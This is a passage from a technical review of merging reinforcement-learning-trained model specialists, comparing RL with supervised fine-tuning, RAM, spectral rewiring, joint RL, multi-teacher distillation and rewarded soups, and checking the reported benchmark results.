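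*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers the explanation that on-policy data keeps the new policy's behaviour close to the old one's. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the base model gives answer A 30% of the time and answer B 1% of the time. On-policy RL rewards both, but the model samples A thirty times as often, so training mostly strengthens A. If an SFT dataset contains only B, the model has to learn an answer it almost never gave.

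The usual measure of the distance between two policies is the KL divergence. A policy that always gives an answer with base probability p has a KL divergence of −ln p from the base model. This is 1.2 for A and 4.6 for B, so the SFT model is much further from the base model even though both models answer correctly. A small change in behaviour makes a small change in weights possible but doesn't guarantee it.

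The effect of the learning rate is hard to separate from the effect of the data. A lower rate moves the weights less per step, and rounding then hides more of the movement. Mukherjee and colleagues relied largely on published checkpoints, whose training settings were not always available. Their comparisons therefore show that training on a model's own answers is associated with sparse changes, but they don't show how much of the sparsity would remain if every run used the same learning rate and number of steps.

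### Which directions the weights move in

A weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which responds to one direction in the layer's input and produces one direction in its output. Each part has a multiplier called a singular value. The parts with the largest singular values account for most of what the matrix does, and their directions are its principal directions. According to *Why RL Updates Look Sparse*, RL largely preserves this structure and avoids the weights most involved in it, while SFT mainly targets those weights. This tendency disappeared in experiments that disrupted the structure. If RL preserves the principal directions, each specialist's update should be less likely to damage what the other specialists rely on.

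Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* that the useful part of the change does lie in the principal directions. They took the strongest components of an RL-trained model's weight changes, projected them onto the base model's leading directions and discarded the rest. With only 1% of the directions kept, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 40.21% on a mathematics competition, compared with 40.31% for the original RL model and 31.67% for the base model. A 7-billion-parameter model that went through RL straight after pretraining needed 30% of the directions to keep nearly all of its gain.

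The two findings are compatible if most of the change lies outside the principal directions but the part that improves reasoning lies within them. Both are also compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the changes are almost full rank, meaning that they involve nearly every independent direction. A direction counts toward the rank however small the change along it is, and rounding to bfloat16 can spread a change that used few directions across many.

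Zhang and colleagues also merged mathematics and code specialists after this projection. The merged model beat the best specialist in each subject at both 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The part of an RL update that the projection discards may therefore contribute to interference but add little skill.

### Evidence that RL-trained specialists merge better

In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained specialists for mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and document ranking. Their main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For each task they trained one specialist with SFT and one with GRPO, then merged pairs of specialists trained by the same method on different tasks. The table gives scores before and after merging with TIES. Each merged score averages all the pairs that include that task's specialist.

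| | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Puzzles | Ranking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT specialists | 61.9 | 60.5 | 63.9 | 86.2 | 52.8 | 65.1 |
| SFT, merged | 56.8 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 | 51.3 | 49.9 |
| RL specialists | 64.6 | 65.6 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 55.7 | 72.2 |
| RL, merged | 63.3 | 64.3 | 90.0 | 64.6 | 53.1 | 67.1 |

Merging lowered the SFT specialists' average score by 23% and the RL specialists' by 7%. Ren and colleagues report a 19% loss for SFT because they give the specialists' average as 61.5, but the five scores average 65.1. The gap between SFT and RL was similar with task arithmetic and DARE, but smaller with plain averaging, which lowered the average score by 26% for SFT and 17% for RL. On ranking, however, TIES lowered scores slightly more for the RL specialists than for the SFT ones. The overall pattern held for two on-policy algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE++,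 and for base models of 3 and 24 billion parameters.

The training setups differed in more than the algorithm. Before RL, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, code and instruction following, so every RL specialist already had some skill in these three tasks. The merged RL specialists lost most on puzzles and ranking, which this fine-tuning did not cover. The shared fine-tuning probably doesn't explain everything, because the merged RL specialists scored 90.0 on instruction following, far above the 63.9 that SFT reached.

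Ren and colleagues credit the smaller losses to three features of RL, starting with on-policy data. They compared the lengths of the task vectors (the square root of the sum of squared weight changes) for SFT, for RL and for supervised training on the model's own successful answers:

| | Mathematics | Code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.50 | 7.75 | 4.83 |
| Supervised, own answers | 2.36 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
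| RL | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Training on the model's own answers shortened the task vector by a factor of about three, and RL shortened it by a further factor of about three. But the RL learning rate was a fifth of the SFT learning rate, which could account for much of the total difference.

Their next explanation is the RL objective. GRPO and similar algorithms weight each answer by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. If answers earn 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, and the model is correct with probability p, the average size of the advantage is

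p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If the model is right with probability p, the average size of the advantage is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when the model is right half the time, 0.18 at 90% and 0.02 at 99%. So the updates should shrink as the model gets better at the task, which is what the paper's title means. GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the average size becomes 2√(p(1 − p)). This still goes to zero as p approaches 1, but more slowly, and is 0.2 at 99%.

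The SFT gradient for a token also shrinks as the model's probability for that token approaches 1, so updates fade on data that the model learns to predict. Ren and colleagues therefore overstate the difference between RL and SFT when they describe SFT as applying updates of the same strength even after the model has converged. Smaller gradients also don't necessarily produce smaller steps, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients.

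The last feature is that RL learns from bad answers as well as good ones. Ren and colleagues trained a version of RL that ignored every answer with a negative advantage. It averaged 68.8 on mathematics, code and instruction following, compared with 73.4 for full RL. It also lost more performance when merged, after the same number of training steps. This is the only one of the three explanations they tested by removing the feature and merging the resulting models.

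Another experiment tested whether RL specialists tolerate any change to their weights or specifically the changes that come from other specialists. Random changes of the same length as the merge hardly hurt either kind of specialist, while moving towards the merged weights hurt the SFT specialists but not the RL ones. This suggests that the direction of the other specialist's changes matters. But the RL specialists' task vectors were about a tenth as long as the SFT specialists', so the merge moved them a much shorter distance. RL specialists also had a lower proportion of sign conflicts, which is better evidence about direction because the proportion doesn't depend on length.

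### Evidence that they merge worse

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, reach the opposite conclusion. They merged published checkpoints, mostly pairs of mathematics models that different groups had trained from the same base model. These are the scores of two 7-billion-parameter pairs on the school mathematics test GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems:

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
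| Base model | 85.97 | 71.48 |
| RL model 1 | 87.33 | 72.54 |
| RL model 2 | 90.82 | 80.06 |
| Average of the RL models' weights | 82.41 | 63.02 |
| SFT model 1 | 86.80 | 71.52 |
| SFT model 2 | 86.17 | 45.54 |
| Average of the SFT models' weights | 94.16 | 71.92 |

Averaging the two RL models gave a model worse than either of them and worse than the base model. The merged SFT model did better than both of the models it combined. Wu and colleagues measure gains against the average score of the two original models, and by that measure the SFT merge gained 13.39 points on MATH. Most of that gain reflects the second SFT model's low score, since the merge beat the first by only 0.4 points. The gain on GSM8K is more substantial.

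The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter models are less clear. At this size, the SFT merge also scored below its parents' average on MATH, by 3.67 points. Wu and colleagues also report identical scores, to two decimals on both tests, for the averages of two different RL pairs, which looks like a copying error.

Wu and colleagues attribute the interference between merged RL models to the sparsity and direction of their task vectors. They think independent RL runs find separate shortcuts, and that combining these disrupts both. In each layer, the task vectors of two RL models were nearly orthogonal (at right angles). But Ren and colleagues treat orthogonality as an advantage, because a change at right angles to another neither reinforces nor cancels it. Two unrelated vectors with millions of entries are also usually nearly orthogonal. Wu and colleagues plot the angles only for pairs of RL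 models, so the plot doesn't show whether pairs of supervised fine-tuned models differ.

Sparsity doesn't cleanly separate their SFT models from their RL models either. One SFT model had 60.39% of its weights unchanged, while one RL model had only 46.53%. They argue that the RL-trained agents in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* were merged under easier conditions because their updates were relatively dense, much like SFT updates.

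The proposed rule, SAR-Merging, adds the task vectors where their signs agree. Where the signs conflict, it keeps the change from the model with the higher Fisher value. It then applies DARE to the smaller changes found in only one model. On the RL pair in the table, it scored 86.59 and 70.78, much better than averaging but below both parent models on both tests.

### Do the two studies conflict?

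The two studies mostly measure different things. Ren and colleagues measured how much of each skill survives when merging specialists for different tasks, all trained by one group from the same starting point. Wu and colleagues mostly tested whether merging two models for the same subject, trained by different groups with different recipes, produces a better model. They acknowledge that they had difficulty finding SFT and RL models with a common base, which limits how well they could control the comparison.

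Two studies report different results for merging mathematics with code. Wu and colleagues merged a 1.5-billion-parameter specialist for each, both trained with GRPO. On the coding test HumanEval, the mathematics specialist scored 32.92% and the code specialist 36.58%, but averaging their weights produced a model that scored only 15.24%. Merging them with TIES raised this only slightly, to 16.46%. In Ren and colleagues' pairwise merges, TIES lowered the RL code specialists' scores by about 2%.

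The difference may come from model size, training recipes or scoring. The code specialist in Wu and colleagues' experiment scored 57.32% on the hard mathematics problems and 4.76% on the school-level ones, which suggests that the scoring often failed to recognise its answers. Groups train their models to format answers differently, so a merged model that mixes two formats could lose marks without losing the underlying skill.

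Zhou and colleagues also merged RL specialists, taking those for each base model from a single group. On SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, they merged specialists for mathematics, code and instruction following. The specialists averaged 31.90 on their own tasks and the TIES merge averaged 32.16, with a slight gain on code. Adding all three task vectors at full strength (λ = 1) gave 32.45. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, a TIES merge of five specialists averaged 55.38, compared with 57.23 for the specialists, and again gained on code. RL training alone therefore doesn't make merged models collapse. Zhou and colleagues had no SFT specialists, so they couldn't test whether RL is better than SFT for merging.

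### On-policy distillation

Zhou and colleagues mainly set out to compare RL with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model scores each token. RL on verifiable tasks instead rewards the answer as a whole. For each task, they trained a student from the same base model and on the same prompts as the RL specialist, which served as its teacher.

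The students were slightly weaker than their teachers but merged better. These are the average scores for specialists and merges:

| | SmolLM3, RL | SmolLM3, distillation | Qwen3, RL | Qwen3, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 31.90 | 30.34 | 57.23 | 56.16 |
| Task vectors added, λ = 1 | 32.45 | 32.06 | 54.81 | 55.64 |
| Task arithmetic, scaled | 26.89 | 27.37 | 50.82 | 51.29 |
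| TIES | 32.16 | 32.71 | 55.38 | 56.19 |
| TSV-Merge | 27.59 | 28.27 | 53.20 | 54.18 |

Distillation produced the better merged model in seven of eight comparisons. In all eight, its merged model gained more or lost less relative to its own specialists. Many of the differences are under a point, and Zhou and colleagues report averages over three repetitions without claiming statistical significance. They also chose the best of several settings for each rule.

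On-policy distillation and RL both train on the model's own answers, so on-policy data can't explain why one merges better than the other. They differ in the feedback they use and the task vectors they produce. For mathematics and code on SmolLM3, distillation changed only about 1.3% of the saved weights, compared with 21 to 28% for RL. Its task vectors were still 60 to 69% as long as RL's, so counting changed weights greatly exaggerates the difference in size. The shorter length might explain some of distillation's advantage in merging. Isolating the effect of on-policy data would require SFT specialists trained from the same base, with task vectors of matched length.

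Zhou and colleagues did match lengths when they added a student's task vector to its teacher's. For code on SmolLM3, the two models had learned the same task from the same prompts, yet 95% of the squared length of the student's task vector was orthogonal to the teacher's. The sum still scored 1.77 points higher than the teacher's vector scaled to the same length, and 2.07 points higher than the student's vector scaled the same way. Nearly orthogonal updates for the same task can therefore combine well, so orthogonality is unlikely to be the only cause of the losses that Wu and colleagues found.

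## Merging language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Some developers already merge RL-trained agents instead of training one agent on everything. UI-TARS-2, from ByteDance, is an agent that browses the web, operates desktop software and plays games. Its developers used RL to train a separate specialist for each domain. As they explain in the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the domains differ so much in their actions, the length of their tasks and the difficulty of collecting experience that large-scale joint RL would have been unstable and too expensive. They took a weighted average of the specialists' weights instead:

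θ_merged = Σ_k α_k θ_k, where every α_k ≥ 0 and Σ_k α_k = 1

Because the α_k add up to 1, this weighted average equals the base model plus Σ_k α_k τ_k. The developers justify averaging by the linear mode connectivity of models that share a pretrained checkpoint, and report that the merged agent preserves each specialist's performance. Connectivity alone doesn't guarantee this, since different skills can still interfere.

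The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes another agent that operates screens, built by merging specialists for web navigation, mobile navigation and locating items on a screen. The specialists were trained with both offline and online RL. According to the report, TIES lost much less performance than a weighted average, but the merged agent could still perform worse than the specialists on some tasks.

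### Signal dilution

Averaging dilutes any change that only one specialist made, such as the change to the fourth weight in the four-weight example. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution and argue that it is the main reason older merging rules work poorly on RL-trained agents.

They studied three public agents that other groups had trained with RL from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. CURE writes code, ToolRL calls external tools, and MemAgent answers questions about very long texts. The density of the task vector, meaning the share of weights that changed by more than 0.00001, was 3.2% for the coding agent, 46.2% for the tool agent and 54.3% for the memory agent.

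Some of these weights are unique, meaning that only one of the three agents changed them, and the rest are shared. Yuan and colleagues added only the unique part of one agent's task vector to the base model. This clearly improved performance on that agent's tasks and barely reduced it on the others. When they shrank the unique part to a third of its size, as averaging three agents would, much of the improvement disappeared.

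### How RAM works

Their rule, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), averages the shared weights but not the unique ones:

1. Make a mask for each specialist. For specialist t and weight i, m_t,i is 1 if |τ_t,i| is above 0.00001 and 0 otherwise.
2. Count the specialists that changed each weight, c_i = Σ_t m_t,i. The weight is shared if c_i is at least 2 and unique if c_i is 1.
3. Merge. At a shared weight, average the changes of the specialists that changed it. At a unique weight, keep the one change at full size. Leave all other weights at their base values.

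A variant called RAM+ also amplifies each specialist's unique changes, multiplying them by

λ_t = 1 + r · clip(ρ_t, 0, α)

Here ρ_t is the number of shared weights that specialist t changed, divided by the number of its unique weights. The clip function caps ρ_t at α. Yuan and colleagues use r = 0.1 and α = 2, so λ_t is at most 1.2.

The amplification is meant to make up for what averaging does to the shared weights. Suppose a specialist's shared changes improve its task by S and its unique changes improve it by U, and that averaging destroys a fraction r of S. To restore the full improvement, λ must satisfy

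(1 − r)S + λU = S + U

which gives λ = 1 + rS/U. If every changed weight contributes equally to the improvement, S/U equals ρ_t. That is a crude assumption, and r is a setting that one has to choose, since nobody measures how much averaging destroys.

In the four-weight example, both specialists changed the first two weights, A alone changed the third, and B alone changed the fourth. Each specialist therefore has two shared weights and one unique weight, so ρ = 2 and λ = 1.2. RAM+ gives

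(0.25, −0.3, 0.05 × 1.2, 0.6 × 1.2) = (0.25, −0.3, 0.06, 0.72)

Without the amplification, RAM gives (0.25, −0.3, 0.05, 0.6). Both rules remove the dilution at the last two weights but give the same values as plain averaging at the first two. The sign conflict at the first weight remains because RAM accounts for whether a weight changed but not for the direction of the change.

TIES also avoids dilution in this example, because it leaves zeros out of its average. But suppose A had changed the fourth weight by 0.000001, and this change survived the trim. TIES would average it with B's 0.6 and get about 0.3. RAM would keep the 0.6, because A's change falls below its threshold. Yuan and colleagues argue that this dilution happens with an agent as sparse as CURE. If TIES keeps the largest 20% of entries and only 3.2% are above the threshold, many of the entries it keeps are noise that can dilute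 other agents' changes.

### How well RAM merged the three agents

Yuan and colleagues scored the merged agents on twelve tests, four for each domain. Averaging their results by domain gives the following table, in which the second row shows each specialist only on its own domain:

| | Coding | Tools | Memory | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.70 |
| Domain's own specialist | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 | 64.43 |
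| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.28 |
| TIES | 41.5 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 60.02 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.33 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 64.82 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.55 |

The merging rules differ mostly on tools and memory. On coding, every merge in the table did slightly better than the coding agent. Dilution of unique weights could hardly affect this agent, because only 6.3% of the weights it changed were unique, and RAM averages nearly all of its changes. The four coding tests may also be a poor check on whether merging preserved its skill, because the memory agent averaged 40.8 on them, about the same as the coding agent.

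Several of the tests are very small. One requires the agent to make several different function calls to answer a real user's request. RAM+ scored 70.83 on it and the tool specialist 58.33. All the scores on this test are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that it has 24 items and that RAM+ got 17 right and the specialist 14. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 14 points, larger than the 12.5-point gap between them. In a longer results table, RAM+ scored 66.67 on the same test, which would be 16 of 24.

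Another tool test seems to have only 16 items. RAM got one more item right than DARE on each of these two tests, which raised its overall average by 0.87 points, more than half of its 1.49-point lead over DARE.

The merged agent surpassed the specialists on the twelve tests in the table, a result Yuan and colleagues emphasise, but not on their larger test collections. On those, the coding specialist averaged 50.92, compared with 49.64 for RAM and 49.04 for RAM+. The tool specialist averaged 77.74, compared with 77.51 and 77.45, and the memory specialist 78.36, compared with 76.08 and 77.57. RAM kept at least 97% of each specialist's score and beat the best older rule in every domain, though by less than a point.

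The evidence for amplification is weaker. Yuan and colleagues compared five values of r on the same twelve tests, and 0.1 had the highest average, so part of RAM+'s lead may come from choosing the setting that suited these tests. They also searched for the best settings of the older rules, however. When they merged only the tool and memory agents, RAM scored slightly higher than RAM+ (76.67 versus 75.86).

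They also merged mathematics, search and tool agents built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tested whether the merged model could still follow general instructions. The base model scored 69.90. Merging with TIES or either version of DARE lowered the score by more than 10 points, while RAM lowered it by 2.51 and task arithmetic by 1.08. A merging method that works well on the specialists' own tasks can therefore damage abilities that none of them was trained on.

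### Spectral rewiring

RAM sorts individual weights. Zhang and colleagues instead sort the directions of each weight matrix, because they found that the useful part of an RL update lies mostly in the base model's principal directions. Their method, spectral rewiring, starts from the singular value decomposition of a base matrix, W_base = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and the diagonal entries of Σ are the singular values. The method then has four steps:

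1. Keep only the k columns of U and V with the largest singular values.
2. Subtract the base matrix from the RL-trained one to get ΔW, and keep only its k strongest components, ΔW_k.
3. Compute M = UᵀΔW_kV, a k × k matrix that describes the update in terms of the base model's directions.
4. Replace the update with UMVᵀ.

Suppose the base matrix is diagonal with entries 5, 4 and 0.1, and k is 2. The matrix's input and output directions are then the coordinate axes. If ΔW has at most two components, the second step doesn't change it, and the projection keeps the four entries of ΔW that link the first two inputs to the first two outputs. The projection sets the other five entries to zero, however large they are.

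"Rewiring" refers to the off-diagonal entries of M. In the base matrix, each input direction feeds exactly one output direction. An off-diagonal entry connects an input direction to a different output direction, so the model can combine features it previously used separately. In an ablation, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 30.73% with only the diagonal entries, slightly below the base model's 31.67%. It scored 38.54% with only the off-diagonal entries and 40.21% with all of M.

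To merge a mathematics specialist with a code specialist, Zhang and colleagues project the mathematics update and add the result to the full code specialist. They compare this method with older merging rules on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They use "task arithmetic" to mean a plain average of the two updates.

| | Mathematics, 1.5B | Code, 1.5B | Mathematics, 14B | Code, 14B |
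|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 40.31 | 27.20 | 74.27 | 56.70 |
| Code specialist | 39.48 | 31.80 | 71.04 | 61.00 |
| Task arithmetic | 36.25 | 31.80 | 71.04 | 54.60 |
| TIES | 42.08 | 31.40 | 73.54 | 63.30 |
| DARE with TIES | 40.05 | 31.70 | 73.06 | 64.30 |
| Spectral rewiring | 43.44 | 32.25 | 74.38 | 63.40 |

Each model answered the competition's 30 problems 32 times each, for a total of 960 answers. At 14 billion parameters, the merged model got one more answer right than the mathematics specialist. At 1.5 billion, it got 30 more right, but the code specialist was already almost as good at mathematics as the mathematics specialist, so this merge didn't have to combine two very different skills. DARE with TIES did better on code at the larger size.

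It is also unclear how much the projection contributes. Zhang and colleagues ran a control that kept the strongest components of the mathematics update without projecting them. It scored 36.25% on mathematics, exactly the same as task arithmetic, and the two also match on the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. The identical results could be a coincidence or a copying error.

None of these merges involved agents that use tools, and some of the method's known failures suggest that agents may be harder to merge. The projection lost more of what a model had learned when its RL training on code started directly from the base model. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the model had to learn new conventions, such as input formats and tool interfaces, that the base model's main directions don't contain. Once supervised training had taught a model those conventions, projecting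 its later RL update recovered full performance. Long training also causes problems. One mathematics model trained for more than 4,000 RL steps scored about 52% before projection and about 43% after.

*ResMerge* (2026) reports that RL task vectors concentrate more of their squared length in a few leading directions than SFT task vectors do, and regards this as a risk for merging. It therefore merges mainly the weaker components, then adds the strongest one back as a small correction that depends on how well the specialists agree. Zhang and colleagues projected only one of their two specialists, so their results don't show what happens when the strongest components of several specialists conflict.

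### Merging and joint RL on AppWorld

Yuan and colleagues could not compare RAM with joint training, because different groups had trained the agents they used. McClendon used the same recipe to train every model, including a jointly trained one. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps. One specialist trained on easy tasks and the other on medium ones.

All the models started from Qwen3-8B and were trained with LoRA. LoRA freezes each base matrix and learns a change of the form sBA, where s is a fixed scale and B and A are matrices. Here B had only 16 columns and A only 16 rows. The agent attempted each task six times. The reward for an attempt was the fraction of the task's hidden unit tests that it passed, and training compared each reward with the average of the other five.

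The test set had 168 tasks, of which 63 were hard, and no model completed more than one of the hard ones. The table gives the number of tasks completed in full and the average fraction of unit tests passed, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks:

| | Tasks completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11 | – |
| Easy-task specialist | 21 | 0.379 |
| Medium-task specialist | 23 | 0.523 |
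| Joint RL | 27 | 0.539 |
| TIES merge | 24 | 0.446 |
| RAM+ merge | 26 | 0.459 |

McClendon compared completed tasks with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one model completed and the other didn't. The joint model completed 14 tasks that RAM+ failed, and RAM+ completed 13 that the joint model failed (p = 1.00). The split between the joint model and TIES was 12 to 9 (p = 0.66). RAM+ and TIES were also statistically indistinguishable.

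These results don't prove that merging performs as well as joint RL, because the experiment could easily have missed a substantial loss. The joint model and RAM+ disagreed on 27 tasks, and with that many disagreements McNemar's test reaches significance at the 5% level only if they split at least 20 to 7, a gap of 13 tasks, or nearly half of what the joint model completed. The two models also behave less alike than their totals suggest, since they completed only 13 tasks in common, about half of each model's total.

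Partial credit is a more sensitive measure because every task contributes to it. Both merges earned significantly less partial credit than the joint model (p = 0.005 for RAM+ and 0.001 for TIES) and the medium-task specialist. McClendon warns against concluding that merging reduces capability, because the models' ranking depends on the measure. The merges completed more tasks than the medium-task specialist but earned less partial credit.

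This objection is weaker when the question is whether merging can replace joint RL. The joint model beat both merges on both measures, and only the size of its lead differed. All these models were also trained with partial credit as the reward. Merging probably did hurt performance here, though with one training run per model, part of the gap could be due to chance.

### Why the merging rule made little difference

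McClendon also measured the cosine between the two task vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. It was between 0.06 and 0.10, although the supports overlapped by about 65%. Where both specialists had changed a weight, the signs of their changes agreed 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The specialists learned something in common, but not much. The cosine between their task vectors rose during training, from 0.002 after the first iteration to 0.103 after the ninth. McClendon also checked whether LoRA makes any two task vectors nearly orthogonal. It does not, since two checkpoints from the same training run had a cosine of about 0.8. Randomly generated LoRA updates of the same shape had a cosine below 0.0001.

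According to McClendon, this explains why RAM+ had no advantage over TIES. RAM treats a weight as shared knowledge if both specialists changed it, but here they changed the same weights in unrelated directions. LoRA makes this overlap likely because the product BA changes nearly every entry of each matrix, regardless of the task. RAM would then average most weights, much as older merging rules do.

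The explanation is plausible but incomplete. With an overlap of 65%, about 35% of each specialist's support is unique, fairly close to the 40.8% that Yuan and colleagues found for their tool agent. RAM therefore had a fair number of unique weights to protect, and it may have helped by an amount too small to detect on 168 tasks.

The training runs were also short, at about 10 iterations each, and the specialists peaked at the fifth, after which their rewards collapsed. Both specialists trained on tasks from the same benchmark that differed only in difficulty. Agents from different domains, or agents that train longer and update all their weights, could interfere more when merged.

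### Merging and joint RL with five specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares the two approaches with more specialists and much longer training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million supervised examples. Starting from this model, they used GRPO to train specialists for mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, as well as one joint model for all five.

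Over nine benchmarks, the model averaged 48.0 before RL, and the specialists averaged 60.2 on their own subjects. Joint RL reached 61.2. Among the merging methods, TIES reached 61.0, task arithmetic 60.2 and plain averaging only 53.7. Plain averaging keeps a fifth of each specialist's change, so its lower score is consistent with dilution. On the tool-use benchmark, TIES scored 61.73, joint RL 60.74 and the tool specialist 59.14.

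Merging did not save compute, however. Training the five specialists took about 15,800 GPU hours, compared with about 10,050 for the joint model. When the researchers gave both approaches a similar budget by stopping each specialist after 200 steps, joint RL did better by an average of 4.15 points. Merging therefore saves compute mainly when the specialists already exist, since combining their weights takes almost none. It is also an option when joint training is impractical for other reasons, as it was for UI-TARS-2.

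### Distilling several specialists into one model

Instead of combining the specialists' weights, one can use them as teachers. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student answers prompts from every domain, and the specialist for each prompt's domain scores its tokens. The student minimises

Σ_t KL(π_student(· | s_t) ‖ π_specialist(· | s_t))

where s_t is the prompt and the answer up to token t. Unlike merging, this requires further training and the specialists' prompts, but each specialist only has to supervise its own domain. Two specialists can push the same weight in opposite directions without forcing a choice between them, because the student can find other weights that satisfy both.

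Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, compared this with merging and joint RL. They trained specialists for the same five kinds of task on two Qwen3 models. Their merge was task arithmetic with λ = 0.6. The averages cover eight benchmarks, and the table also shows the two on which a merge might be expected to struggle, a hard test of instruction following (IFBench) and a test of tool use (BFCL):

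| | 4B, average | 4B, instructions | 4B, tools | 8B, average | 8B, instructions | 8B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.0 | 30.3 | 63.9 | 42.0 | 25.9 | 58.6 |
| Specialists | 63.9 | 49.0 | 72.2 | 53.8 | 42.8 | 64.9 |
| Merge | 63.7 | 41.0 | 71.8 | 53.7 | 37.0 | 63.5 |
| Joint RL | 62.3 | 39.8 | 71.3 | 54.6 | 37.9 | 65.6 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 47.3 | 72.4 | 53.2 | 42.8 | 62.2 |

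The average scores for merging, distillation and joint RL were within 1.4 points of each other at both model sizes, but merging lost much of the specialist's gain over the base model on instruction following. The merged model kept 57% of that gain at 4B and 66% at 8B, while distillation kept 91% at 4B and all of it at 8B. Joint RL lost about as much as merging, so combining weights can't be the only cause.

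Wu, Yang and colleagues link the loss to how the domains relate. Mathematics, science and code helped each other. For example, a specialist trained on mathematics also improved at science by about 5 points. The task vectors for instruction following and tool use were nearly orthogonal to the rest. A merge with λ = 0.6 adds 60% of each task vector, so a domain that gets no help from the others might keep roughly 60% of its gain. This fits the IFBench results for instruction following, but not the results for tool use, where the merge kept 95% of the gain at 4B and 78% at 8B.

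Merging and joint RL could also do better than the specialists, which distillation rarely did. On the 2025 AIME at 8B, the mathematics specialist scored 39.2, the merge 41.4, joint RL 45.7 and distillation 37.1. The distilled student is rewarded only for resembling its teachers, not for correct answers, so its training does not encourage it to outperform them. All three methods made correct answers more frequent on AIME problems that the base model could already sometimes solve, but none increased the number of problems that a model could solve at least once in 32 attempts.

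Merging the trained specialists took minutes. Distilling them took less than a fifth as much compute as training them had. Joint RL, which doesn't need specialists, took about 60% as much compute as training them. Distillation therefore used the most compute of the three when the specialists' training is included.

Distillation also averaged slightly higher than TIES in *To Mix or To Merge*, at 61.57 compared with 61.00, and used about 1,450 GPU hours. Student models that instead copied answers written by the specialists averaged 60.53, so having the student write its own answers seems to help. According to the same paper, the developers of the language models GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash favoured multi-teacher distillation even though it takes more compute. The researchers guess that the developers valued being able to adjust each teacher's influence and the training schedule during training,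 but this is not the developers' own account.

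## Blending policies trained on different rewards

The rewards for a single task can conflict. A walking robot saves energy by slowing down, and a summary that covers more of an article has more chances to get something wrong. A developer who knows the right balance in advance can train one policy on a weighted sum of the rewards, but a user who wants a different balance needs another training run. Merging could avoid this. The developer would train one specialist per reward from the same starting point, and the user could then adjust the trade-off by changing how much each specialist contributes.

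### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, developed this idea for models fine-tuned with RL. For two rewards, they fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on each and interpolate the weights:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_1 + λθ_2, with λ between 0 and 1

With more rewards, the mixing weights still add up to 1. The user can choose λ after training.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another. On a plot of the two rewards, the Pareto-optimal policies form a curve called the Pareto front. The baseline trains a separate policy on (1 − μ)R_1 + μR_2 for each balance μ, so it needs one run for every point on the curve, while a rewarded soup needs two runs in total.

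The method rests on two hypotheses. One extends linear mode connectivity to several rewards: on every reward, a merged policy scores at least the weighted average of the specialists' scores. The other is that the merged policies are Pareto-optimal, so mixed-reward training can't beat them. The first can hold while the second fails, as an example with two weights, x and y, shows:

R_1 = −(4x² + y²)

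R_2 = −((x − 1)² + 4(y − 1)²)

The specialists are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and each scores 0 on its own reward and −5 on the other. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), scores −1.25 on both rewards, much better than the specialists' average of −2.5 on each. But training on an equal mix of the rewards gives (0.2, 0.8), which scores −0.8 on both. R_1 depends more on x and R_2 more on y, so the best compromise keeps x near the first specialist's value and y near the second's. Interpolation with a single λ can't reach this point because it moves x and y by the same fraction. Fisher merging would find it if the Fisher values matched the curvature of the rewards. For quadratic rewards of this kind, Rame and colleagues prove a limit on how much interpolation can lose.

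In their language experiments, they used PPO to train LLaMA-7B to write summaries, with one reward model for completeness and one for factual accuracy. Merging and mixed-reward training produced similar fronts. Merging did slightly worse on news articles (0.367 versus 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 versus 1.186), measured by the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better.

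### A humanoid with two running styles

Rame and colleagues also merged controllers trained by on-policy RL. The controllers ran a simulated humanoid in the Brax physics engine, with rewards of the form

R = velocity − α Σ_t a_t²

where a_t is the action at time t and α sets the penalty for large actions. They first trained a base policy with PPO for 500 million interactions at α = 0.1. From this policy they trained two specialists for 100 million interactions each, also with PPO. The "risky" specialist had α = 0, so only speed counted, and the "cautious" one had α = 1. The policy network had six layers of 512 units, which comes to more than a million weights.

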